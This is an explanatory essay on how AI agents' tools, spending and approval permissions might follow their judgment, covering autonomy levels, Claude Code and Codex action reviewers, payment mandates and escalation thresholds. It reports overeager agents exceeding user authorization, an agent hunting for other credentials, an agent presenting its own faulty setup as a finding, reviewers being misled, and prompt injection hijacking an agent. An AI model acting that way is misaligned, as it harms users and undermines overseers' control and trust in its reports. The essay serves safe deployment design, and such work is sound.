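# Granting AI agents permissions according to their judgment rather than their skill

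## Skill, judgment and permission in AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by taking actions through software tools, whereas a chatbot only answers. OpenAI says its model GPT-6 Astra can fill out online forms, update customer records, organize a calendar, and install and test software. The deployer, usually a company but sometimes a single person, puts the agent to work and decides which tools it may use, how much money it may spend, and when it may act without a person's approval. These decisions make up the agent's permissions. One proposal is that deployers should widen an agent's permissions when it has shown good judgment, for instance by asking for help at the right time or refusing a request it should refuse, rather than relying on benchmark scores alone.

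A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and approval rules. The same model can behave differently in different harnesses. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with rival models on computer tasks picked to provoke misbehavior, running them all in a generic harness. This harness lacked the automatic review of actions and the policy on when to ask for confirmation that users of OpenAI's products normally have. Astra still caused fewer misaligned outcomes than the other models, and it did even better with OpenAI's default protections in place. A deployer therefore grants a permission to a model in a particular harness, and good behavior in that harness is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in another.

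An AI agent's autonomy, meaning how far its permissions let it act without a person approving each step, is separate from the tools it can use. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision. That agent has more autonomy than one that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback.

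### The proposal in premises

Skill is how well an agent completes fully specified tasks that it should complete. Judgment is how well an agent decides whether to act, ask, refuse or stop, given what it knows and what is at stake. Suppose a customer wants a refund for a lost parcel, but one company record lists it as lost and another as delivered. The agent needs skill to work out the amount and enter it correctly in the payment system, but it needs judgment to notice the conflict and pass the case to a person instead of picking the more convenient record. Passing a decision to a person is called escalation.

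With those definitions the proposal is a short argument:

1. A permission exposes the deployer to loss. An agent with no access to the payment system cannot send money to the wrong customer.
2. How much of the exposure turns into actual loss depends on whether the agent acts when it should not.
3. Skill scores do not measure whether an agent acts when it should not.
4. Permissions should therefore follow evidence that does measure it.

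Few people will dispute that permissions create exposure. The claim about what turns exposure into loss is too simple, because an agent can also lose money by botching a task it was right to attempt or by refusing legitimate work. Skill affects the risk of botching a task, so it still matters when deciding permissions, but the argument opposes deciding on skill alone.

The claim about skill scores rests on how researchers build benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks they use to compare models. Feng and colleagues observe that current evaluation focuses on how accurately an agent completes tasks on its own. On such a test, the agent should do every task. A sensible request for help usually scores zero, the same as a confident mistake, so an agent loses no points by always proceeding without asking.

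### A thousand refunds

An agent can be more skilled than another but have worse judgment. In an invented example, a company receives 1,000 refund requests. Agent A settles all of them itself, 960 correctly and 40 wrongly. Agent B settles 900 correctly and 10 wrongly, and escalates the other 90 to an employee, who we assume settles them correctly. On a benchmark that counts correct settlements, A scores 96% and B scores 90%.

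If a wrong refund costs $200 and an escalation costs $10 of the employee's time, Agent A's 40 wrong refunds cost $8,000. Agent B's 10 wrong refunds cost $2,000 and its 90 escalations cost $900, for a total of $2,900.

B makes 30 fewer errors than A but escalates 90 times, or three times for each error avoided. A is therefore cheaper only when an error costs less than three escalations, here $30. That is the case for some businesses. If an error costs $20, A costs $800 in total and B costs $1,100, so a deployer handling very small refunds would be right to prefer A, even though it never escalates.

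B is cheaper because it picked out the requests it was likely to get wrong, not because it asked often. If A escalated 90 requests at random, it would catch an average of 3.6 of its 40 errors and cost $8,180, slightly more than if it never asked. An agent that escalated all 1,000 requests would cost $10,000. At these prices, escalating a request saves money only when the chance of getting it wrong is above 5%, since 5% of $200 is $10. A deployer who knows only how often an agent asks cannot tell whether it can identify the requests it is likely to get wrong.

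Skill can make up for missing judgment, up to a point. An improved version of A that made only 14 errors, still without ever escalating, would cost $2,800, slightly less than B. But B would be cheaper again if an error cost more than $225. The more an error costs, the more those last few errors matter, and the less a deployer should care about the price of a question.

### Autonomy as a design choice

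If skill does not determine an agent's permissions, someone has to choose them. Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington mainly argue that developers can deliberately set an agent's autonomy, whatever its capability. For example, a developer can require a capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a much weaker one run unattended on a small, well-bounded job.

They sort autonomy into five levels according to the role left to the user. To show that the levels do not depend on capability, they use one agent with the same model, tools and computer at every level. Each time, they ask it to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

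| Level | User's role | What happens with the request |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and carries out the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarizes reports on demand and completes lines of code. |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads reports while the user analyzes data, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. |
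| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which literature to explore further. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over directly. |
| L4 | Approver | The agent picks its own sources and datasets. It turns to the user for a password or an access key, and to confirm the format of the report. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch. |

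Feng and colleagues describe these levels without prescribing which agent should get which. Their open questions show why that is hard. For L3 they ask when an agent should consult its user, and for L4 how an agent can reliably know which actions are consequential enough to need approval, both of which are questions about judgment. At L1 the user starts or approves every action, so an agent with no sense of when to ask does limited damage. At L4 the user hears from the agent mainly when the agent decides to ask for approval or a rule the user wrote beforehand requires it. Moving an agent from L1 to L4 therefore gives it much of the decision about when to involve a person, even if no one has checked that it decides well.

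The paper sketches a way to evaluate autonomy, called an assisted evaluation. Testers first run the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it falls short of a chosen pass rate, they let a user approve and reject actions, then give advice, and so on, until the agent passes. The least involvement it needs to pass determines its level. If the pass rate for the refund agents is 95%, Agent A, which costs the company $8,000, passes alone and is rated L5. Agent B, at 90%, fails alone but passes once a person deals with the cases it hands over, so it gets a lower rating of about L4.

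Feng and colleagues offer the procedure as an early idea for classifying how an agent operates, with a view to certificates that would state its maximum level. Deployers need not treat the result as a recommendation. Still, the procedure measures how much help an agent needs to succeed and does not assess whether the agent asked for that help at the right moments.

### Capability as a ceiling

Feng and colleagues leave open how a company should pick the level. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), a group at ExxonMobil, take up that question in *Separating Capability from Permission*, using two scales instead of the earlier work's one. The first scale rates what a system can do. C1 is a model that returns a result when someone calls it, C2 is an adviser, C3 is a junior operator, C4 is a senior operator, and C5 is a system that can run an entire operation.

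The other scale rates what the company allows. At A1 an agent performs a single bounded task each time a person calls it. At A2 it gives advice, and people carry out every action. At A3 it acts under supervision, and its actions must have human approval, be reversible, or come with a way to limit harm. At A4 people set the goal and the limits but no longer approve individual steps, even irreversible ones. At A5 the agent decides and acts by itself within policies that people authorized in advance. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

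A system's capability limits its permitted level, so a C3 system may operate at A3 at most. Reviewers then assess whether the risk is acceptable, weighing the possible impact, whether people can undo the agent's actions, and who is accountable for the result. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower level. They send an application back for redesign if it is too risky even at A1.

ExxonMobil has deployed two systems below their ceilings. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It rates C4 because it can break that goal into steps and direct several specialized agents, but the company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data downstream. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 written field reports a year. It rates C3 but runs at A2, only as an adviser, because the company has no independent record to check its conclusions against and nobody can undo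 a wrong choice of equipment once it is installed in a well.

This is a sound way to contain risk, and a clear improvement on letting capability alone determine permissions. But its two main inputs are what the system can do and what could go wrong in the setting, and it does not define the particular agent's past behavior as an input. Zheng and colleagues come close when they write that a company can start the data system at A2, "build confidence" and advance to A3, or go back if conditions change. They do not say what that confidence should consist of, how much is enough, or which behavior should send the system back.

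The data system already requires a supervisor to approve consequential actions, and it keeps audit logs that nobody can alter. A company could use these records to work out how often the agent proposed a repair that the supervisor had to stop, and how often it raised a doubt that turned out to be justified. Such a reviewed history of an agent's decisions in one kind of work is a track record. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues use a track record to decide an agent's level.

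### What a high score leaves open

Deployers who have no track record to go on tend to rely on published scores, but a high score does not guarantee that a model can do real work to an employer's standard. The research group Epoch AI merges results from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 lead the index, roughly tied. In a November 2026 test, Epoch gave these two models and four others real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

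In an earlier round, in October, Epoch tried six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders checked each result against the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of them on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count a score of 65% as a failed task, since Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from a person. They add that the models may have earned their points on the easier requirements. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended tasks or ones that called for judgment.

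Two models can have the same index score but different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks the index down for the previous pair of models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company that chose an agent to write software by overall score would have picked the worse model for the job.

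Both leaders of the index fell short of the employee standard, which is good evidence about the limits of an index. It doesn't show that poor judgment caused the shortfall, because Epoch's requirements cover many things, and weak design and poor judgment lower the same score. In the October round, Fable 5.1 produced a chart so crowded that it failed to communicate, which is a weakness in design. Another failure looks much more like poor judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too small a text budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as a key finding about those models, when it should have stopped and checked its own set-up.

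Another test of professional work separates the two models that tie on Epoch's index. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, though they called it bad at software engineering. On the alignment part of the benchmark, which tests roughly whether a model acts as people intend, Astra scored 37.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 9.3%. Much of the difference came from healthcare and insurance tasks in which Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data.

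A deployer would want an agent to behave this way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the alignment result but is unconvinced by it. He considers the model very intelligent but very unwise, and says it struggles to work out what its user wanted and often drifts beyond the task. This is one reviewer's impression, based partly on other users' reactions. But he and SemiAnalysis could both be right if a model can be careful with insurance records and careless about the scope of a programming job. A deployer would then need evidence from the kind of work the permission covers, because a general rating for judgment would mislead in much the same way as a general rating for skill.

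### Whether judgment is only another skill

A skeptic may argue that deciding when to ask is one more skill and belongs in the benchmarks, since agents do it well or badly, developers can train it and testers can score it. This is a fair point about terminology. The proposal doesn't require judgment to be mysterious, and if benchmarks scored it properly, deployers could use them.

The version that matters to a deployer is the prediction that agents' judgment will improve along with their skill, so an ordinary skill score will be a guide to both. This prediction has some basis, because an agent that cannot follow a refund policy cannot tell which requests fall outside it. Also, as errors become rarer, fewer cases need a person, which is how the improved agent A overtook B.

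An experiment could settle whether skill scores are enough to decide an agent's permissions. Researchers would score many agents on skill and, separately, on judgment, using situations in which the right move is to ask, refuse or stop. They would then give all the agents the same permission in the same kind of work and record the losses. If skill scores alone predicted those losses as well as both scores together, deployers would not need to measure judgment. If agents of equal skill differed consistently in judgment, and the difference predicted which of them caused larger losses, skill scores would not be enough. Benchmarks that score acting and abstaining separately supply part of this evidence, but they do not measure how much loss either ability prevents.

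The choice of agents would matter a great deal. The skeptic's prediction has to hold among current models with similar skill scores, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, because a deployer in December 2026 is choosing among models like these. If a model from 2023 were compared with one from 2026, the newer one would probably do better on both scores, which would make skill look like an excellent guide to judgment.

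## What an agent can be permitted to do: tools, money and acting without approval

That experiment requires giving several agents the same permission, which means matching their tools, budgets and access to customer records as well as their autonomy. A deployer who wants to widen a permission a little also has to know which part to widen. The table splits a hypothetical refund agent's permission into eight settings.

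| Setting | What the deployer decides | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Which software the agent can call | The order database and the refund form, but not email |
| Read or write | Whether it can change what it finds | It reads orders and writes only refunds |
| Data | Which records it can open | Orders from the past 90 days, without card numbers |
| Amount | How much it can spend, per action and in total | $50 a refund, $1,000 a day |
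| Frequency | How many times it can act | One refund per order, 40 a day |
| Duration | When the permission ends | After 30 days |
| Approval | Which actions need a person's consent first | A customer's second refund in a month |
| Delegation | Whether it can hand work to other agents | No |

Only the approval setting determines how autonomous the agent is. The tool and money settings limit how much damage an unapproved action can do, so a deployer can loosen one and tighten another. A company that lets an agent issue $5 refunds by itself might be safer than one whose agent proposes $5,000 refunds to an employee who approves nearly everything.

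### Settings the model cannot change

A deployer who wants to cap an agent's refunds at $50 can set the limit more firmly in the harness than in an instruction to the agent. The agent may misread an instruction, or a customer may talk it into an exception.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users write rules that allow a tool, require the user's approval before it is used, or deny it. Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. Anthropic stresses that Claude Code enforces these rules, not the model. Written instructions affect what the model tries to do, but not what Claude Code allows.

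OpenAI controls its coding agent, Codex, with a sandbox and a separate approval policy. The sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, limits which files Codex can change and whether it can reach the internet. The approval policy determines when Codex must ask for approval. Under the loosest policy OpenAI lists, Codex never asks. This is a modest permission when the sandbox only lets Codex read files, but it gives Codex full access to the machine when the sandbox is switched off.

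### One action, from request to refusal

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a software project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out a group by matching their names, and issued a command to delete them.

In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives the order of the checks, which would treat the deletion like this:

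1. Claude Code compares the command with the user's rules. A rule against deleting branches on the server would stop it here. Suppose the user has not written one.
2. Claude Code lets most read-only actions and edits inside the project folder through without review. The agent could therefore list the branches freely, but deleting them does not qualify.
3. The command goes to the classifier. It first gives a bare yes or no, with instructions to err toward blocking. If it flags the command, it examines the same material again and reasons step by step.
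4. The classifier blocks the deletion, because the request was vague, nobody can easily undo the action, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.
5. The agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The user can lift many of these blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the exact branch. That approval covers one action unless the user says it also applies to later ones. A user can also add a restriction in conversation, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block matching actions. However, Claude Code may drop that message when it shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must always apply.

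The order of the checks also matters to a company building its own agent. In Anthropic's developer kit, a request first passes through hooks, which are pieces of the company's own code, and can end at a function in which the company makes the final decision. Anthropic warns that some configurations approve a request before it reaches that function. A company that wanted to cap the day's refunds at $1,000 would therefore do better to track the total and enforce the limit in a hook.

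### Letting a classifier approve

In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves most commands and file changes one by one. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and stop paying close attention after a while. A sandbox avoids the prompts, but someone has to configure it for each new capability, and tasks that need the network break the isolation. Users can also skip all prompts, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. Auto mode is meant as a middle way, and recent versions of Claude Code start in it by default.

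Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data out, and 17% of 52 real overeager actions, in which the agent, trying to finish its task, went beyond what the user had authorized.

The second look explains much of this pattern. If Claude Code had relied only on the quick yes-or-no check, it would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions but missed only 6.6% of the overeager ones. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer needless interruptions. The refund company faced the same choice when it weighed the harm of a wrong refund against the inconvenience of a question.

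The 17% figure is rough, since it represents about nine actions out of 52, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also measured it with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the classifier, whereas the default is now Sonnet 5. But the figure is more useful to a deployer than the lower one from synthetic attacks, because it comes from real actions by agents trying to help. Anthropic calls auto mode a big improvement for people who had switched off all the checks, and arguably a step backward for people who were reading every request carefully.

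In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorize overwriting the project's history.

### The action, not the agent's record

The classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, which may contain an attacker's text. Adding both back made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions.

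This material doesn't cover earlier sessions, so an agent that has behaved well in a thousand sessions gets the same treatment as one on its first day if the conversation and the proposed action are the same. Anthropic excludes older models such as Opus 4.5 from auto mode, but that rule doesn't depend on how a particular deployer's agent has behaved.

The count of blocked actions is the closest thing to a record of an agent's judgment, but Claude Code keeps it for no longer than a session. Even a longer count would be poor evidence of bad judgment, because Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. A careful agent could be blocked many times at a company that runs its own servers and has not listed them as trusted.

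Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them. A deployer who counted an agent's questions in auto mode would partly be measuring the effect of the setting, and could wrongly conclude that the agent doesn't know when to ask.

### How Codex compares

Codex has a similar feature, in which a second Codex agent reviews requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it changes only who answers a request and leaves the sandbox and the approval policy as they were.

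*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Codex completed 9,280 of them within the sandbox, without review. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted somebody. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. After the denials, Codex found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

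| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip review | Most reading, most edits in the project folder, and most actions that the user's rules allow | Routine actions that the sandbox permits |
| What the reviewer receives | User messages, tool calls and project instructions | User messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their results |
| Acceptable actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real actions | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
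| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| After repeated blocks | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Stops the agent after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

OpenAI invented its test cases, while Anthropic collected its own from real sessions, and the two companies probably defined "overeager" differently. Their results therefore don't show that Codex's reviewer misses about half as many overeager actions as Anthropic's.

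Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. They also acknowledge that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

They also hope that people will one day trust agents with the same permissions as employees. Employers normally look at how someone has behaved in the job before giving them more authority. Auto-review does not do this, but it keeps transcripts of its sessions by default, and OpenAI suggests analyzing them before changing permissions. If people reviewed the decisions, the transcripts could become a track record, as could ExxonMobil's audit logs.

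Delegation complicates all these checks because the instructions one Claude agent gives another take the place of the user's messages, so whatever the first agent asks for looks authorized. Claude Code therefore reviews the task before handing it over, the second agent's actions as it works, and its report at the end. If the classifier flags the report, the first agent still receives it, with a warning attached.

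### Spending money

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a way for agents to pay without seeing the user's card details. The user must pass a security check for every purchase. According to Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves with something like a fingerprint. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects users will eventually delegate purchases within limits on spending, category or time, instead of approving each one.

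Limits of this kind already exist in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open specification that Google announced in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, now hosts its development. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who tells an agent to buy shoes when the price drops below $100, and then goes away.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* handles this with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorized. A user who is present sees the final purchase and approves it. If the user will be absent, they instead sign an "open" mandate that states the conditions in advance. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it fills in a "closed" mandate with the exact details and signs it with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check the closed mandate against the open one, and must use ordinary,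 predictable code for this, never a language model.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the limits on payment that a user can set, including these:

- a minimum and maximum for each payment
- a total budget across repeated payments
- how often the agent can pay, and how many times in all
- a list of merchants it can pay
- the earliest and latest dates for a payment

A mandate can also expire, and AP2 recommends the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task. In the specification's example, the user lets the agent spend up to $200 at one merchant within one hour, and the agent makes a $199 purchase.

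Version 0.2 of the protocol defines the payment range in whole cents, but the short example beneath the definition gives the maximum as 100.50, which looks like dollars. If two companies' programs used different units, a cap could be wrong by a factor of 100. The protocol also doesn't cover delegation from one shopping agent to another.

### Why a cap on each payment is not enough

Suppose the refund agent can pay up to $50 without approval, and a fraudster finds a story it always accepts. If nobody notices, 400 refunds of $50 in one day will cost the company $20,000. A program that checks each refund against the cap will pass all 400. An honest agent can also get around the cap by splitting a $120 refund into three payments of $40 to solve the customer's problem.

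A daily total of $1,000 would stop the fraud after 20 refunds. A limit of $100 per customer would not stop it if the fraudster had 200 accounts, because the limits would add up to the same $20,000. For the same reason, the payments vendor Dakota does not add a payee to an agent's list unless the agent also has an overall ceiling. Otherwise, each new payee would bring a new budget.

AP2's budget covers the whole life of a mandate, so a user who wanted a daily limit would have to sign a new mandate each day. Dakota offers caps on the amount and number of payments within a time window, for each payee and for the agent as a whole. A refund agent would need similar caps in the company's own payment system, because AP2 is for purchases.

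Even a daily cap only limits the loss per day. If an employee reviews the refunds once a week, the fraudster can take $7,000 before anyone looks. A deployer choosing the cap therefore has to know both how much the agent needs to spend and how quickly somebody would notice a problem.

### When the bank refuses

Sometimes someone other than the deployer must also consent. On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on an earnings call that the bank would not let "just any outside agent" in, because the risk to clients and the bank was too great. A bank spokesperson explained in Joshua Hong's *Fortune* report, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026), that JPMorgan refuses access when it detects an outside agent trying to get into an account with the customer's login details. Customers can still authorize services called open banking providers to pass on their account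 information.

*Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that other large American banks are restricting agents too. There is little public evidence that agents have misbehaved in customers' accounts. *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites an Axios report that some agents appeared to exceed their customers' instructions, but Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

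JPMorgan's refusal makes sense without that evidence. An agent with a customer's password can see and do whatever the customer can online, with no spending limit of its own and no expiry date. The bank also can't tell from the password which agent is using it, so it has no reliable way to treat an agent with a good record differently from one with none.

In August 2026 the German firm Scalable Capital gave ChatGPT, Claude and Grok limited access to its investment platform. The assistants could analyze portfolios and place trades that the user approved, but they could not make payments or withdraw money. JPMorgan's decision affects Meta's Muse agent, and Meta told *Fortune* that it is developing a standard way for personal agents to identify themselves to companies. Banks would need something like this before they could grant access according to an agent's conduct.

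### Authority to spend and authority to judge

An agent can stay within every limit and still make a bad purchase. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent that plans a family vacation on a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The family authorized every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered. "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge," writes Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI.

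She wants people to eventually stop approving every purchase, because she thinks an agent that needs approval each time only makes checkout faster. She wants mandates to record the user's priorities, the trade-offs the user would accept, and when the agent must check with the user, such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". She also wants rules set in advance on who pays when an agent stays within its budget but ignores the user's wishes, and a duty for agents to serve their users rather than merchants.

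Her central claim is right, but mandates can do more than she suggests. AP2 lets developers define new conditions, as long as each comes with an exact procedure for checking it. "Nothing nonrefundable" could be such a condition if merchants labeled their tickets reliably. A merchant that is unsure what the user wants can also require the user to return and confirm. The user can easily specify the correct weekend too, if they think of it.

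An instruction like "Close enough to the beach, unless the hotel is really special" is much harder to turn into a check. Users will also leave things out, because nobody can list every way a vacation might go wrong. The agent has to use its judgment on whatever the mandate doesn't cover. A $5,000 budget limits what a poor choice can cost the family, but it doesn't show how likely the agent is to make one.

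### Least privilege

Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets no more access than its task needs. An agent that issues refunds needs the refund form but not the system that pays suppliers, and handling every refund correctly is no reason to give it access to that system.

Access that the task doesn't require brings no benefit, so even a small chance of misuse makes it not worth granting. Suppose misuse of the supplier system would cost $500,000, and the agent's excellent record suggests a one in 10,000 chance of it each year. Granting access would give the company an expected loss of $50 a year and no benefit, and a better record would only reduce the loss.

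An agent's track record reflects its own decisions, but an attacker can influence those decisions by planting instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, a technique known as prompt injection. Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, found that the hackers who robbed it in October 2026 had hijacked an AI tool during the attack. Once an attacker controls a trusted agent, its past good judgment offers no protection, and the damage depends on what the agent can access.

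Least privilege therefore sets an upper limit on a permission, much as a system's capability does in Zheng and colleagues' work. Within that limit, good conduct can justify requiring fewer approvals or raising the refund cap, because the company gets something in return for the extra risk.

OpenAI applies the rule to its own staff's use of Codex. *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. But convenience can lead users to grant broader permissions. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost anything it writes in that programming language. Claude Code suspends broad rules like this one when a user enters auto mode, so that the commands go through the classifier.

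The practical objection is that nobody knows exactly what a task will need before the agent starts. In another case from Anthropic's log, an agent ran into a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials. Leaving spare credentials within reach would have saved it some time, but they might have belonged to a different task or given the agent far more access than this one required. It is better to let the agent request more access and to grant it narrowly. For example, when Claude Code runs a command in a sandbox, the agent can name the websites that the command needs. If the classifier approves, Claude Code opens those sites for that command only.

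## Measuring whether an agent asks for help at the right time

An agent that can request wider access has to decide when a request is worth interrupting someone, just as it has to decide when to escalate an uncertain refund. At the refund company, a wrong refund costs $200 and an escalation $10, so escalating saves money when the chance of an error is above 5%. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) states this comparison as a general rule and tests how closely models follow it.

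### The escalation threshold

Write *p* for the agent's chance of being right, *E* for the cost of an error and *H* for the cost of a person's help. A correct action costs nothing. The agent is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so acting costs (1 − *p*) × *E* on average, while escalating costs *H* every time. The agent should therefore escalate when

*H* < (1 − *p*) × *E*

Dividing by *E* and rearranging gives

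*p* < 1 − *H*/*E*

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold. If an error costs four times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%, and the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. The threshold is 95% for the refund company and 50% for the business whose errors cost $20.

The rule works only if the agent estimates *p* accurately. If the refund agent overestimates its chances by 10 percentage points, it will act on cases where its true chance is only 85%. Acting on those cases costs $30 each on average, while asking a question would have cost $10. An agent that underestimates its chances wastes money on unnecessary questions.

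The rule also assumes that the person who answers is always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops that assumption. The paper studies a small AI model that hands work to a stronger one, but the algebra also fits a human helper. If the helper is right with probability *q*, the threshold becomes *q* − *H*/*E*. If an employee got 90% of the escalated refunds right, the company's threshold would fall from 95% to 85%, so the agent should ask less often.

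The helper's accuracy has to be measured on the cases the agent escalates, which are often hard for the helper too. In a test on 257 programming tasks, Shaikh's larger model solved 81% overall but only 56% (54 of 97) of those the smaller model had failed.

### Where eight models draw the line

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on five kinds of recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, which of two films a viewer would prefer, and whom a driver would want a self-driving car to save in an accident.

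In each trial the model made a prediction, then chose whether to implement it or escalate. Most trials included a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The researchers varied this accuracy to see how reliable a prediction had to be before a model would act on it. They fitted a line to the results and defined a model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which it escalated half the time.

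The last column below applies the escalation rule in reverse. It shows how many escalations would together have to be as bad as one error for each threshold to be the right one.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 escalations |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
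| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line stayed above half even at perfect accuracy. None of the thresholds is wrong in itself, because nobody had told the models how bad an error would be. But a deployer who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, without changing any settings, would go from an agent that acts as if an error were 11 times as bad as a question to one that acts as if it were about twice as bad.

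Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious than smaller ones. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. All eight models are well behind the leaders of December 2026, so their thresholds are a poor guide to those of today's agents. The lack of a pattern is more useful, because it means a deployer has to measure a new model's threshold and can't infer it from related models.

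The researchers then removed the hint and compared how often each model escalated with how often it had escalated at each stated accuracy. From this they inferred what accuracy the model seemed to assume for itself. The model was overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case, or 66%. This measures confidence only indirectly, because removing the hint might make a model more or less cautious for reasons unrelated to its confidence.

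An average can hide serious errors in both directions. GPT-5-mini's assumed accuracy averaged 80%, close to the 78% it achieved. But its assumed accuracy was 38 points too low on one group of loan applications and 27 points too high on one group of Wikipedia comments, so a lender and a website moderator could have opposite problems with the same model.

### What prompting and fine-tuning changed

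DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, and let them reason longer. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the 75% threshold.

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

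For Qwen, neither change helped much alone. More reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, and the cost information had little effect without more reasoning. The results with more reasoning are less precise than the others because they come from 50 scenarios per condition instead of 250.

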